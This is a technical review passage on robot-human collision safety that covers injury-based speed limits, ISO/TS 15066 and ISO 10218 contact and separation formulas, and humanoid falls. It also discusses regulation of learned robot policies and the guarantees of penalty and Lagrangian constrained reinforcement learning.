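Haddadin, Haddadin and colleagues (2012), in *On Making Robots Understand Safety*, built injury data into the robot's controller. The method starts in the laboratory. Researchers drop a weight with a particular tool shape onto tissue, using many combinations of mass and speed, and a medical specialist classifies the damage. For each shape and body part, they record the highest speed at each mass that caused no injury, or nothing worse than they are prepared to accept. While the robot works, its controller then repeats these steps:

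1. Calculate the effective mass in the direction of movement u, using m = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u). The matrix M describes how the arm's mass resists movement of the joints, and J translates joint movement into tool movement. Both depend on the arm's pose.
2. Choose the injury data for the tool and for the body part it might hit.
3. Look up the highest permitted speed for that effective mass.
4. If the commanded speed is higher, reduce it to the limit.

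This was an early way to build knowledge about injury into a controller. The cap works the same way whether a programmer or a learned policy chose the movement, so it can serve as a safety filter. If it also operates during training, the policy can gain speed by choosing poses with a low effective mass, which makes a collision less harmful.

Later, a Munich group that includes Haddadin tried the method on a real robot arm. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues, 2024), the robot drove a screwdriver and the edge of a circuit board into pigs' toes held against a wooden wall. The speeds suggested by the injury data were 0.1 metres per second for the screwdriver, with an effective mass of 1.5 kilograms, and 0.2 metres per second for the board, with an effective mass of 1.92 kilograms. The screwdriver left imprints in 8 of 16 successful hits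 and the board in all 13, but neither caused a cut or a deeper injury.

At that speed the screwdriver has a kinetic energy of 0.0075 joules. The filter on Mulkana and colleagues' palm-reaching arm allows 0.30 joules, 40 times as much. The comparison doesn't prove their limit unsafe, because an open palm can move away and the screwdriver might have been harmless at higher speeds too. But a limit set without considering the tool could be far too high when the arm holds something pointed.

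### How well a pig's foot represents a hand

The data behind those speeds came from 351 impacts on pigs' dew claws, small toes used in place of fingers, and 117 on chicken drumsticks. A machine dropped masses of 0.5 to 8 kilograms onto them at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. The impactors were a wedge, a pointed corner and a metal sheet about 1.5 millimetres thick.

Pig skin withstood much more force than chicken skin. The pointed corner cut pig skin at an average of 496 N and chicken skin at 78 N, and the wedge cut them at 1,279 N and 93 N. Human skin on the back of the hand is about 2.3 millimetres thick, which is within the range for pigs and thicker than a chicken's. But slaughterhouses heat pig skin, which toughens it, so a speed limit based on pigs may be too high to prevent cuts in people. The evidence for bone is better. The metal sheet injured pig bones at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 N, and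 an earlier cadaver study found that most human fingers clamped in a car window broke at 1,011 to 2,129 N, though one outlier broke at 291 N.

Another weakness is that Kirschner and colleagues tested each combination only three times, which they say is too few for statistical conclusions. If three impacts cause no injury, the true risk at that setting could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. Results at neighbouring masses and speeds make such a high risk less plausible, but a "no injury" entry in the table does not rule out injury at that setting.

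In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests with feet that could swing away. They mounted each foot on one pendulum and struck it with another, 720 times in all. The masses and speeds that caused injury were more than twice as high as in the clamped tests. Below 0.5 metres per second, the wedge and sheet caused no cuts. The pointed corner caused none when the foot's pendulum represented a hand and forearm, but cut the skin in 16.7% of impacts when it represented a whole arm. A robot that handles pointed parts can therefore cut a worker's skin at low speed even if the hand is free to move.

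Real tools often strike at an angle and slide along the skin. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, ran 1,080 tests of this kind. Skin cuts fell from 80 at an angle of 70 degrees to 27 at 45 degrees, while scrapes rose from 19 to 31. Overall, sliding blows caused fewer injuries than direct ones.

They also converted the earlier results into limits on kinetic energy, ½mv², which a robot can calculate before contact. For each type of injury, the limit is the 5th percentile of the energies at which that injury occurred. About one in twenty of the recorded injuries therefore happened below the limit, although the researchers say they aim for no injury.

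### Calculated and measured forces

Engineers who limit force instead of energy need to know how hard a robot will press. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, tested whether the simple contact formula in that specification can predict this for a clamped hand. They calculated the speed at which each of four commercial robots should press with no more than 280 N, treating the hand as immovable. Each robot then struck a spring-and-damper device with the stiffness of a hand, at a central and an outer point of its workspace:

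| Robot | Speed | Force, central point | Force, outer point |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
| TM5-700 | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |

The TM5 exceeded the intended force by 147 N. Using a more accurate effective mass for the Franka robot made the prediction worse. This mass was lower than the standard's estimate, so the formula allowed a speed of 0.55 metres per second, and the measured force at the central point rose to 413 N. For a person's back, the formula usually overestimated the force, which would slow the robot unnecessarily.

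Better mass estimates can't correct for the detection delay and braking distance, which the formula leaves out. Kirschner and colleagues recommend measuring each robot and mapping how force varies with speed and position. A designer of a learned policy could use such a map to choose a starting speed limit, but would still need to test the finished workplace. They estimate that testing three contact points for two body parts takes more than five hours, and any change to the workplace requires a new test, which is a serious burden when engineers keep retraining the policy.

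The measuring device also has to respond like a body. IFA and Fraunhofer IFF used pendulum tests on people to derive "biomechanical corridors", bands that describe how human body parts respond to a blow. Engineers can check devices such as IFA's own KDMG-KOLROBOT against these corridors. A test with such a device covers only the conditions that engineers try, so approval of one mode, or one version of a policy, is little evidence that the next is safe. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), researchers drove a Pepper service robot into body-like measuring devices at its autonomous target speed of 0.3 metres per second. Its remote-controlled mode was faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force.

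### When the whole robot falls

A humanoid can injure someone just by losing its balance. If a 42-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 206 joules, nearly 700 times the energy that Mulkana and colleagues' filter allows. Limiting the speed of the robot's arms does not reduce this energy, and cutting the power can cause the fall.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a robot of this weight with a material that is soft in normal use but stiffens on impact. When they dropped a 5-kilogram weight from a metre, a 12-millimetre layer cut the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons. To decide where to put the padding, they simulated 1,300 falls caused by pushes, power loss, obstacles and slipping. The unprotected robot broke after one or two dynamic falls, while the padded one survived more than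 thirty.

They also trained a policy to limit damage to the robot when it falls. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable solution, so they recorded expert demonstrations of safe falls and rewarded the robot for imitating them while reducing impacts on its joints. It learned to land on protected areas, such as its thickly padded knees. The objective they describe includes no term for a person in the way, so the robot could turn towards a bystander as it moves to land on its padding.

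The measurements have the same gap, because pressure-sensitive film recorded impacts on the robot, the floor and a punching bag, but not on a dummy or tissue. When the robot's arm struck the bag, padding reduced the peak pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. The lower figure (800 N/cm²) is almost three times the 75th percentile of the pressure Han and colleagues' volunteers could bear on the palm. A brief blow to a bag isn't comparable to slow pressure on a hand, so these figures don't establish whether the padded arm would injure someone.

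Wang and colleagues showed that padding protects the robot and reduces the load on its surroundings, but they did not measure harm to people. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes an experiment that suggests a way to do so. A 200-kilogram mobile robot moving at 2 or 6 kilometres per hour struck a child dummy fixed to a wall, and researchers assessed the head and neck injuries. To test a humanoid's fall this way, researchers would have to place the dummy, lying or standing, where the robot lands.

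## How safety standards turn measurements into rules

Standards committees turn measurements of pain and injury into limits that engineers can apply. They also negotiate what to do where measurements are missing and how much risk or cost to accept. The main documents for factory robots are the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) and ISO 10218, a two-part standard whose 2025 edition incorporated most of that specification. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers the complete installation.

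### Who settles the numbers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. Its *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) names robot manufacturers, safety authorities and integrators (the companies that build robots into workplaces) as the main interested parties. It lists employers, employees and trade unions among others the standard can affect. All these groups had the chance to help draft it.

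Some of the people who paid for the evidence also helped write the rules. According to KANBrief (2014), the newsletter of a German commission on safety standards, an expert committee of the German Social Accident Insurance was active on the ISO committee and, with IFA, had commissioned research on the hazards. This probably helps explain why the contact limits rely so heavily on German data.

Other numbers came out of long argument, including the reliability required of safety functions, such as the circuit that stops the robot when someone comes too close. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that the revised Part 1 accepts a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 257 years of continuous operation. ELE Times reports that the committee took years to agree on this figure, which is close to what designs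 with duplicated circuits traditionally achieve. During the revision, KANBrief (2023) argued against requiring one fixed level of reliability for every application. The final text is a compromise that, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, gives each safety function a default level, from which a designer may depart after a more thorough risk assessment.

The standard is voluntary, but it has legal effect in the European Union. On 7 September 2026 the EU's Official Journal listed both parts under the Machinery Directive, so a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements they cover. *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak standards office's edition, ties this presumption to the "normative" clauses, which contain requirements, rather than the "informative" parts, which only offer guidance.

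### The limits that the 2025 revision kept

Three annexes in Part 2 matter most for people working near a robot. Annex L, on the distance a robot must keep, is normative. Annex M, on contact limits, and Annex N, on how to check them, are informative.

Fraunhofer IFF (2019) called most of the contact limits provisional, because no complete set of reliable values existed when the committee published them. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that the 2016 pressure limits came from the Mainz pain study, and that the drafters estimated the limits for impacts and blunt clamping from older literature. Fraunhofer's later experiments were supposed to supply the missing values.

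The newer results did not reach the 2025 edition. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds that Annex M retains the 2016 values for 29 body regions. Zanella and colleagues also describe the limits as unchanged. IFA writes that the newer results have gone to the standards committees for the next revision. *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, says that work on ISO 15066-1, which will cover biomechanical thresholds and data, began in June 2025. Until it is published, factories will keep using the Mainz pressures, which Fraunhofer disputes, and limits at which contact already hurts most people.

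Annex M is only informative, but an integrator can't ignore it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the main text refers to the annex and that a new clause requires integrators to measure force and pressure during contact. An employer may still set stricter limits.

### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure under set values. The main control is the robot's speed before contact. The formula for that speed comes from the two-mass model of a collision:

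1. Soft tissue acts as a spring with stiffness k. Compressing it with a force F stores an energy of F²/2k.
2. A robot with effective mass m_R hits a stationary body part with effective mass m_H at speed v. At the moment of greatest compression, both move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum shows that the spring then holds an energy of ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H.
3. Setting the two energies equal, with F at its limit, gives the highest permitted speed:

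v_max = F_max / √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the inputs from the 2016 specification. For the chest, the force limit is 140 N, the stiffness is 25 N/mm and the effective mass is 40 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 7 kg, the reduced mass μ is 5.96 kg. The specification doubles the force limit to 280 N for a brief blow, so the robot may move at up to 280 / √(5.96 × 25,000), or 0.73 metres per second. The same calculation for the hand gives 1.38 metres per second. Without the doubling, the limits would be 0.36 metres per second for the chest and 0.69 for the hand.

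Zanella and colleagues treat a clamped body part as infinitely heavy, so that μ becomes the robot's own effective mass. The table uses the doubled force limit for a free body part and the ordinary limit for a clamped one:

| Body region | Force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed if free | Speed if clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.73 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
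| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.90 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| Hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.38 m/s | 0.19 m/s |

Of the three body parts, the hand has the highest speed limit when it is free and the lowest when it is clamped, because it is the lightest and the stiffest. The limit for the robot arm that collects screws from a worker's palm therefore drops to a seventh when the worker rests that hand on the bench. Mulkana and colleagues' policy receives no signal that there is a hard surface under the hand.

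The same model gives a rough check on their safety filter. At 0.30 joules, their 0.93-kilogram gripper would exert about 133 N on a free hand, which is within the specification's limit for a blow, and about 212 N on a clamped hand, which exceeds the 140 N limit for clamping. Both forces are well above the researchers' own 50 N limit.

The result also depends on the robot's effective mass, which the specification estimates as half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole payload. An arm with 12 kilograms of moving parts and a 1-kilogram load counts as 7 kilograms in every pose. Zanella and colleagues find this estimate too cautious in many poses, which slows the robot. In others, the true effective mass is higher than the estimate, so the permitted speed is unsafe. An engineer can check the poses along a fixed path, but a learned policy may pass through poses that nobody has checked, so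 its safety filter should calculate the effective mass as the arm moves or assume the worst case.

### One collision, several readings

The formula gives a clear answer only if the engineer knows which kind of contact to assume. Kirschner and colleagues considered a robot that hits a clamped hand and backs away within half a second. They found five ways to assess this collision under ISO/TS 15066, because the specification's two criteria, whether the hand is free to move and how long the contact lasts, conflict in this case.

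If only its duration matters, the collision counts as transient and the engineer may use the hand's ordinary mass of 0.6 kilograms. A white paper from the certification company TÜV Austria supports classifying short contacts this way. For the four robots that Kirschner and colleagues examined, the allowed speeds were then 1.25 to 1.29 metres per second, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 metres per second when the hand was treated as immovable. The researchers did not test the higher speeds because they expected forces above 500 N, the limit of their measuring device.

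A third reading still assumes that the hand cannot move, but replaces the specification's estimate of the robot's mass with a more exact one. The last two readings use measurements instead of the formula. One applies the limit for clamping (140 N) and the other the limit for a blow (280 N), so an engineer can pass or fail the robot on the same measurement, depending on the reading.

Kirschner and colleagues proposed separate terms for whether the person can move ("constrained" or "unconstrained") and for the phase of the force ("dynamic" or "quasi-static"). Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition keeps the old terms, quasi-static and transient contact, and defines them by whether the body part can recoil. That wording favours the stricter reading for a clamped hand, but if Annex M is unchanged, it still contains the higher limit for the first half-second. Until the committee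 settles the matter, it is safer to train and test a policy against the clamping limit wherever the robot could trap a hand.

Sources also disagree about how contact area affects the force limits. Zanella and colleagues take the limits to assume a contact area of at most one square centimetre, so that doubling the area would double the permitted force and speed. IBF Solutions says that pressure limits matter mainly for sharp edges, and force limits for broad surfaces. On that reading, a larger area lowers the pressure but doesn't raise the force limit. This second reading fits the way Fraunhofer applies its limits. It is also safer, because the first would let a policy hit harder just by making contact with a flatter part of the gripper.

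### Going faster within the same limits

In the formula, a lower effective mass allows a higher speed. Zanella and colleagues describe one way to reduce the effective mass of an arm that has more joints than its task needs. Such an arm can reach the same point in many poses, so its controller can choose one with a lower effective mass in the direction of a likely collision.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's variable impedance controller commands the motors so that the arm reacts to an outside push as if it were a lighter object on a spring and damper. The controller varies this apparent mass with the direction of movement. In simulations of a simple three-joint arm and a Franka robot, it reached higher speeds than two conventional controllers while staying within the specification's speed limit.

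Reducing a robot's effective mass raises its permitted speed more for some body parts than for others. Halving the mass from 7 to 3.5 kilograms raises the limit for the chest from 0.73 to 0.99 metres per second, but for a free hand only from 1.38 to 1.43, because the hand's small mass already largely determines the reduced mass μ.

The motors would also have to make the arm behave as if it were lighter before the contact force peaks, or the person would feel its real mass. In the two-mass model, the peak comes after (π/2)√(μ/k), which for the 7-kilogram robot is about 24 milliseconds at the chest and 4 at the hand. An engineer should therefore test such a controller on a measuring device before relying on the higher speed.

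Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, limit energy directly. Their controller tracks how much energy the robot may still use, a quantity called the "tank". Speeding up draws energy from the tank, and braking returns it. If a command would use more energy than the tank holds, the controller scales the force down, to zero if necessary, without changing its direction. When someone pushes the robot, a virtual damper removes any energy above the limit. The method needs no model of the arm's mass and works for any commanded force, so an engineer could place it between a learned policy and the motors as a safety filter. They validated it in simulation.

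Benzi and colleagues argue that the speed formula is too cautious, partly because it assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues disagree about that assumption, arguing that the force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, so whether the bodies bounce afterwards doesn't affect it. Their argument is convincing within the two-mass model, so the crude mass estimate remains the main source of unnecessary caution.

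Limiting energy can be stricter than limiting speed, because the tank caps all of the robot's kinetic energy, although a free hand absorbs only a small part of it. For a blow to the hand, the specification's energy limit is 280² / (2 × 75,000), or 0.52 joules. A 7-kilogram robot reaches this limit at 0.39 metres per second, whereas the formula allows 1.38. But the slower speed keeps the force within 280 N even if the hand is clamped.

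### Speed and separation monitoring

For speed and separation monitoring, ISO/TS 15066 calculates the distance the robot must keep by adding six terms:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first term is how far the person walks, at speed v_h, while the system reacts (T_r) and the robot comes to a stop (T_s). The second is how far the robot moves towards the person, at speed v_r, before it starts to brake. B is the robot's braking distance. C is how far a hand or arm can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it. The last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person (Z_d) and the robot (Z_r).

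If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it has to assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. Suppose that the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and that the robot needs 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 metre per second and 0.1 seconds from 0.25. With plausible values for the sensor terms, the distances are:

| Term | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.64 m | 0.32 m |
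| Robot's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| Braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.01 m |
| Intrusion before detection | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Error in person's position | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Error in robot's position | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| Total | 1.21 m | 0.68 m |

More than half of the first total comes from the person's own movement. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it stops sooner, which gives the person less time to walk towards it. The formula does not protect someone who runs. A worker running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds before the faster robot has stopped, and the two could collide while the robot is still moving.

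Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition moved the formulas into Annex L and made them binding. They expect monitoring or physical separation to remain the better choice for many fast applications, because force limits slow the robot so much. In a handover, even the slow robot in the example would have to stop 0.68 metres from the worker, and power and force limiting would have to govern the rest of its approach.

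One advantage of distance monitoring for a learned policy is that nobody has to predict what the policy will do. The distance calculation holds as long as the assumed robot speed and stopping distance cover every pose, speed and load the policy can reach. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) includes a binding method for measuring stopping times and distances, and safety functions that limit them.

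### When the task program is a learned policy

Under the 2025 standard, an integrator must verify and validate the whole application, including its task program. In a robot trained by reinforcement learning, the policy replaces much of that program. ISO does not mention machine learning in its list of main changes, so how the rules apply to a learned policy is open to interpretation.

Retraining is the easier case because it changes the task program and therefore the application. The 2025 edition requires a risk assessment to consider 22 tasks, up from 10, and Hartmann and colleagues name application changes and software integration among the additions. On a plain reading, an integrator who loads a retrained policy has to reconsider the risk assessment, even if the robot, gripper and screws are the same. For example, if the palm-reaching arm used to come down from above and now sweeps in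 from the side to save time, it might trap the worker's fingers against a fixture, a contact that the earlier assessment never covered.

A policy can also behave differently without retraining. If a worker wears a bulky glove or holds out the other hand, the arm may take a path it has never taken before. No file has changed, so nothing prompts a new assessment. The revised standard requires checksums, short codes that reveal any change to the safety settings. They would show that someone had raised the speed limit, but not that an unchanged policy had started moving the arm at its permitted speed near a worker's face.

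A list of the movements seen in testing is therefore a weak basis for approving a learned policy. It makes more sense to assess everything the policy could do within limits it can't override, such as a monitored speed and a restricted working area. The integrator would look for the worst contact within those limits. If retraining left the limits, tool and workplace unchanged, much of the earlier assessment could still apply. But if the worst case is a clamped hand, the robot would have to move slowly even when no hand is clamped.

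Testing every version physically is expensive, and Hartmann and colleagues hope that validated simulations will eventually replace much of this testing. For now, simulation seems better suited to finding which contacts to measure, since even the specification's formula underestimated some of the forces that Kirschner and colleagues measured.

The policy should not serve as the safeguard, because testing alone cannot practically demonstrate the required reliability. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less often than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, a developer would need about 6.8 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. That would take about 770 years on a single robot, and retraining would restart the count. For conventional safety circuits, engineers can calculate reliability from the known failure rates of components. That calculation does not cover a neural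 network's choices, which can be dangerous even when every component works perfectly.

A limit is most secure when the robot's hardware can't exceed it. The revised Part 1 introduces a category of weak robots, Class I, with at most 10 kilograms of moving mass, a top speed of 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of 50 N. Ferraro and colleagues, who analysed the final draft, stress that these values must be the most the arm can reach without safety functions restricting it. No policy, however badly trained, could make such an arm exceed them. The standard therefore accepts less reliable safety functions for Class I robots.

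Even so, 50 N can still hurt. Ferraro and colleagues write that it is below the Mainz limits for every part of the body, and it is below all the force limits in the specification, the lowest of which is 65 N for the face. But it is almost twice the 90th percentile of the pain thresholds that Muttray and colleagues measured at the chewing muscle, so 50 N from a small edge there would hurt more than nine in ten of their volunteers. Ferraro and colleagues also found the draft unclear on how to test the force. It gave the minimum contact area as half a square centimetre in one place and one square centimetre in another, and did not clearly define clamping force. The classification leaves out the tool, which the integrator has to assess separately.

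### People and robots outside the standard

ISO wrote the standard for robots used near working adults. It excludes healthcare, household products, service robots that the public can approach, and any site open to the public or to adults who don't work there. So it doesn't cover a robot that bathes patients, like the one in He and colleagues' simulations.

The exclusions also affect factories. When an integrator mounts an arm on a mobile platform, Part 2 doesn't cover the hazards of the platform's movement. The arm can comply with the contact limits, but other rules cover the risk that the base runs over someone's foot.

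Humanoids are harder to make safe, because an emergency stop that cuts the power can make them fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the use of key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

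### New law in Europe, questions in the United States

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027, only four months after the Official Journal listed the new robot standard under the directive. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) list the standards the Commission wants the European standards bodies to write or revise for the regulation.

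The Regulation, as the EU adopted it in 2023, requires manufacturers to have an independent body assess safety components that perform a safety function and have wholly or partly self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. The same applies to such systems embedded in a machine. This rule does not obviously cover a policy that only chooses movements while conventional circuits enforce the speed and force limits. It is much more likely to cover a learned safety filter. "Self-evolving" clearly describes a system that keeps learning while in use, but it less naturally describes a network whose training ended before delivery.

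Retraining can create legal duties under the Regulation even if the policy performs no safety function. A digital change that the manufacturer did not plan can count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A factory that retrains its own robot to work faster could therefore become responsible for showing that the altered machine is safe.

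The United States has adopted the 2025 text as a national standard, R15.06-2025, according to Wiley Industry News' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (2025). The government is still gathering evidence on humanoid robots. On 23 November 2026 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute, asked the public eight questions about humanoids at work, including which hazards deserve the most attention, how the robots affect workers' trust and workload, and what tests would show how safe they are in realistic conditions. The notice mentions updatable or adaptable software among the features that experience with older robots may not fully cover. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the notice proposes no new rules. Comments are open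 until 22 February 2027.

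## What the theory of constrained learning can guarantee

Engineers can apply a limit, such as 140 N for a clamped hand, to a learned policy through a penalty, a cost budget or a safety filter, and there are theoretical results for each. Some proofs guarantee only that violations are low on average. Others guarantee that there are none, but they require the designer to know much more about the robot and the person.

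### Penalties

Suppose that a hasty policy earns 0.5 points more per handover than a careful one, because it arrives sooner, but exceeds the force limit in 1% of handovers. If each violation costs p points, haste changes the expected reward per handover by

0.5 − 0.01p

Haste raises the expected reward for any penalty p below 50. With a penalty of 20, it still gains 0.3 points on average, so training moves the policy towards it. Rarer violations need larger penalties. If haste broke the limit once in 1,000 handovers, p would have to exceed 500. The designer has to choose p before knowing how often the trained policy will break the limit.

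Penalties used in practice can be tiny. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to push a wooden block. Their basic reward subtracts one point per step until the block reaches its target, and the force term subtracts 0.2 points for each step in which the force reaches 50 N. Leaving discounting aside, finishing one step sooner offsets five steps of excessive force, and 500 N incurs the same penalty as 50 N. The robot was pushing wood and had an emergency stop, but this penalty would do little to protect a worker's palm.

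A large enough penalty can work. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe. Their proof separates safe states from those in which failure has not happened yet but has become unavoidable, such as an arm moving too fast a centimetre above the palm. They assume that the system has no randomness and that an unavoidable failure arrives within T steps. Any penalty above this value is then sufficient:

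p* = [ R_U · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T

R_U is the highest reward per step once failure is unavoidable. R_out is the highest reward for a step that ends outside the safe states, and R_in is the lowest for a step that ends inside them. V_min is the total reward of the best safe behaviour from the least favourable safe state, and γ is the discount factor. If the robot loses one point per step, with γ = 0.99 and T = 20, a penalty of 124 points is enough even if V_min is −100, the total reward when the robot never finishes. This penalty is about 600 times the one Lin and colleagues used.

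A real hand can twitch, so the assumption of no randomness is a strong one. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance when no policy can rule out failure. With a very large penalty, the palm-reaching arm's best policy could be never to approach the hand. Massiani and colleagues also warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration during training.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, raise a different objection to fixed penalties. When the designer subtracts points in proportion to the force, there are some problems where no penalty weight gives the right answer. Their example is to minimise cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit ε, with x between 0 and π/2. If cos(x) stands for the time a handover takes and sin(x) for its force, the best permitted solution uses exactly the force ε. But if the designer minimises cos(x)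 + c·sin(x) instead, any weight c below 1 gives the maximum force, and any weight above 1 gives no force.

Ramirez and colleagues add that a constraint is easier to audit than a penalty. An inspector can check whether a robot stays below 140 N, and can see that raising the limit to 160 N relaxes it. Lowering a penalty weight from 3 to 2 may relax the limit just as much, but it looks like routine tuning. They accept penalties for preferences, and a designer might reasonably use one to smooth the arm's movements.

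### Budgets and the price of a violation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the constrained Markov decision process as the problem

maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R_t ]  subject to  J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ C_t ] ≤ d

R_t is the reward at step t, C_t is the cost, such as force or a count of violations, and d is the budget. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget.

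The Lagrangian method turns this back into a problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. It charges a price λ for each unit of cost, and adjusts the price during training:

1. Improve the policy on J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d).
2. Measure the cost J_C of the new policy.
3. Replace λ with λ + η·(J_C − d), or with zero if that is negative, where η sets the size of the adjustment.

The penalty per violation, λ, rises while the policy exceeds its violation limit and falls while the policy is below it. Suppose the limit in the handover example is violations in 0.2% of handovers. The best policy hurries in a random fifth of handovers, which reaches the limit and earns an extra 0.1 points per handover on average. While λ is below 50, always hurrying scores best, so violations occur in 1% of handovers and λ rises. Once λ passes 50, never hurrying scores best, so violations stop and λ falls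 again. At exactly 50, the expected penalty for hurrying equals the points it gains, so every mixture of hurrying and not hurrying scores the same, including always hurrying.

This example shows how little the main theorem on the subject guarantees. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a general class of policies, replacing the constraints with weighted penalties gives the same best value as solving the constrained problem directly. The theorem is compatible with Ramirez and colleagues' example because a policy can choose at random, and random mixtures can reach the solutions that a fixed weight skips. But as Massiani and colleagues point out, equal values don't guarantee a safe policy, because some of the policies that score highest under the correct weight still violate the constraints.

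The theorem also has conditions that a real robot may not meet. It holds only approximately for policies with a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the two values can differ when the designer knows the system's behaviour only within a range and wants the limit to hold throughout it. In the paper's example, the difference disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. Designers who train in simulation without knowing the stiffness of a worker's hand face this kind of uncertainty.

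Much of the later work tries to stop the Lagrange multiplier from oscillating. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) compare the ordinary update to a controller that reacts only to accumulated error. They damp the oscillations by adding a term for the current error and another for how fast the constraint cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates and compensates for disturbances, but leaves testing on real robots to future work. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) change the update so that the multiplier no longer jumps between extremes. They still judge success by whether the mean constraint cost stays within its limit.

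Achiam and colleagues had tried to keep every policy close to the budget throughout training. Their method, constrained policy optimization, estimates the cost of a new policy from data collected with the old one. It then picks the best policy whose estimated cost is within budget and whose behaviour differs from the old policy's by no more than a set amount δ. The true cost can still exceed the budget, but only up to a bound:

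J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the cost can exceed its budget by up to 1,400 times ε under this bound. The bound is valid but far too loose to protect a hand. A stricter version of the update guarantees that the cost stays within budget, but Achiam and colleagues rejected it because its steps would be too small in practice.

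Their method is now mainly a point of comparison. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods dominate constrained learning that doesn't use a model of the environment. Designers usually add the Lagrangian penalty to a standard algorithm such as PPO, which updates the policy steadily, or SAC, which needs less data but can misjudge how good an action is. The same paper notes that methods with formal guarantees often rely on restrictive assumptions, such as an initial policy that already meets the constraints.

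### An average budget is not a ceiling

Even a perfect solution to the constrained problem limits only the expected cost. Suppose that one policy presses with 200 N in 2% of contacts and 0 N in the rest, while another always presses with 10 N. By average force, the first looks gentler. Other measures reverse the order:

| Measure | 200 N in 2% of contacts | Always 10 N |
|---|---|---|
| Average force | 4 N | 10 N |
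| Chance of exceeding 140 N | 2% | 0% |
| Average of the worst 5% of contacts | 80 N | 10 N |
| Highest force | 200 N | 10 N |

A budget of 5 N for the average force would accept the first policy and reject the second. Yet when Fraunhofer clamped volunteers' palms with a small metal block, the pain thresholds it recorded ranged from about 10 N to about 200 N.

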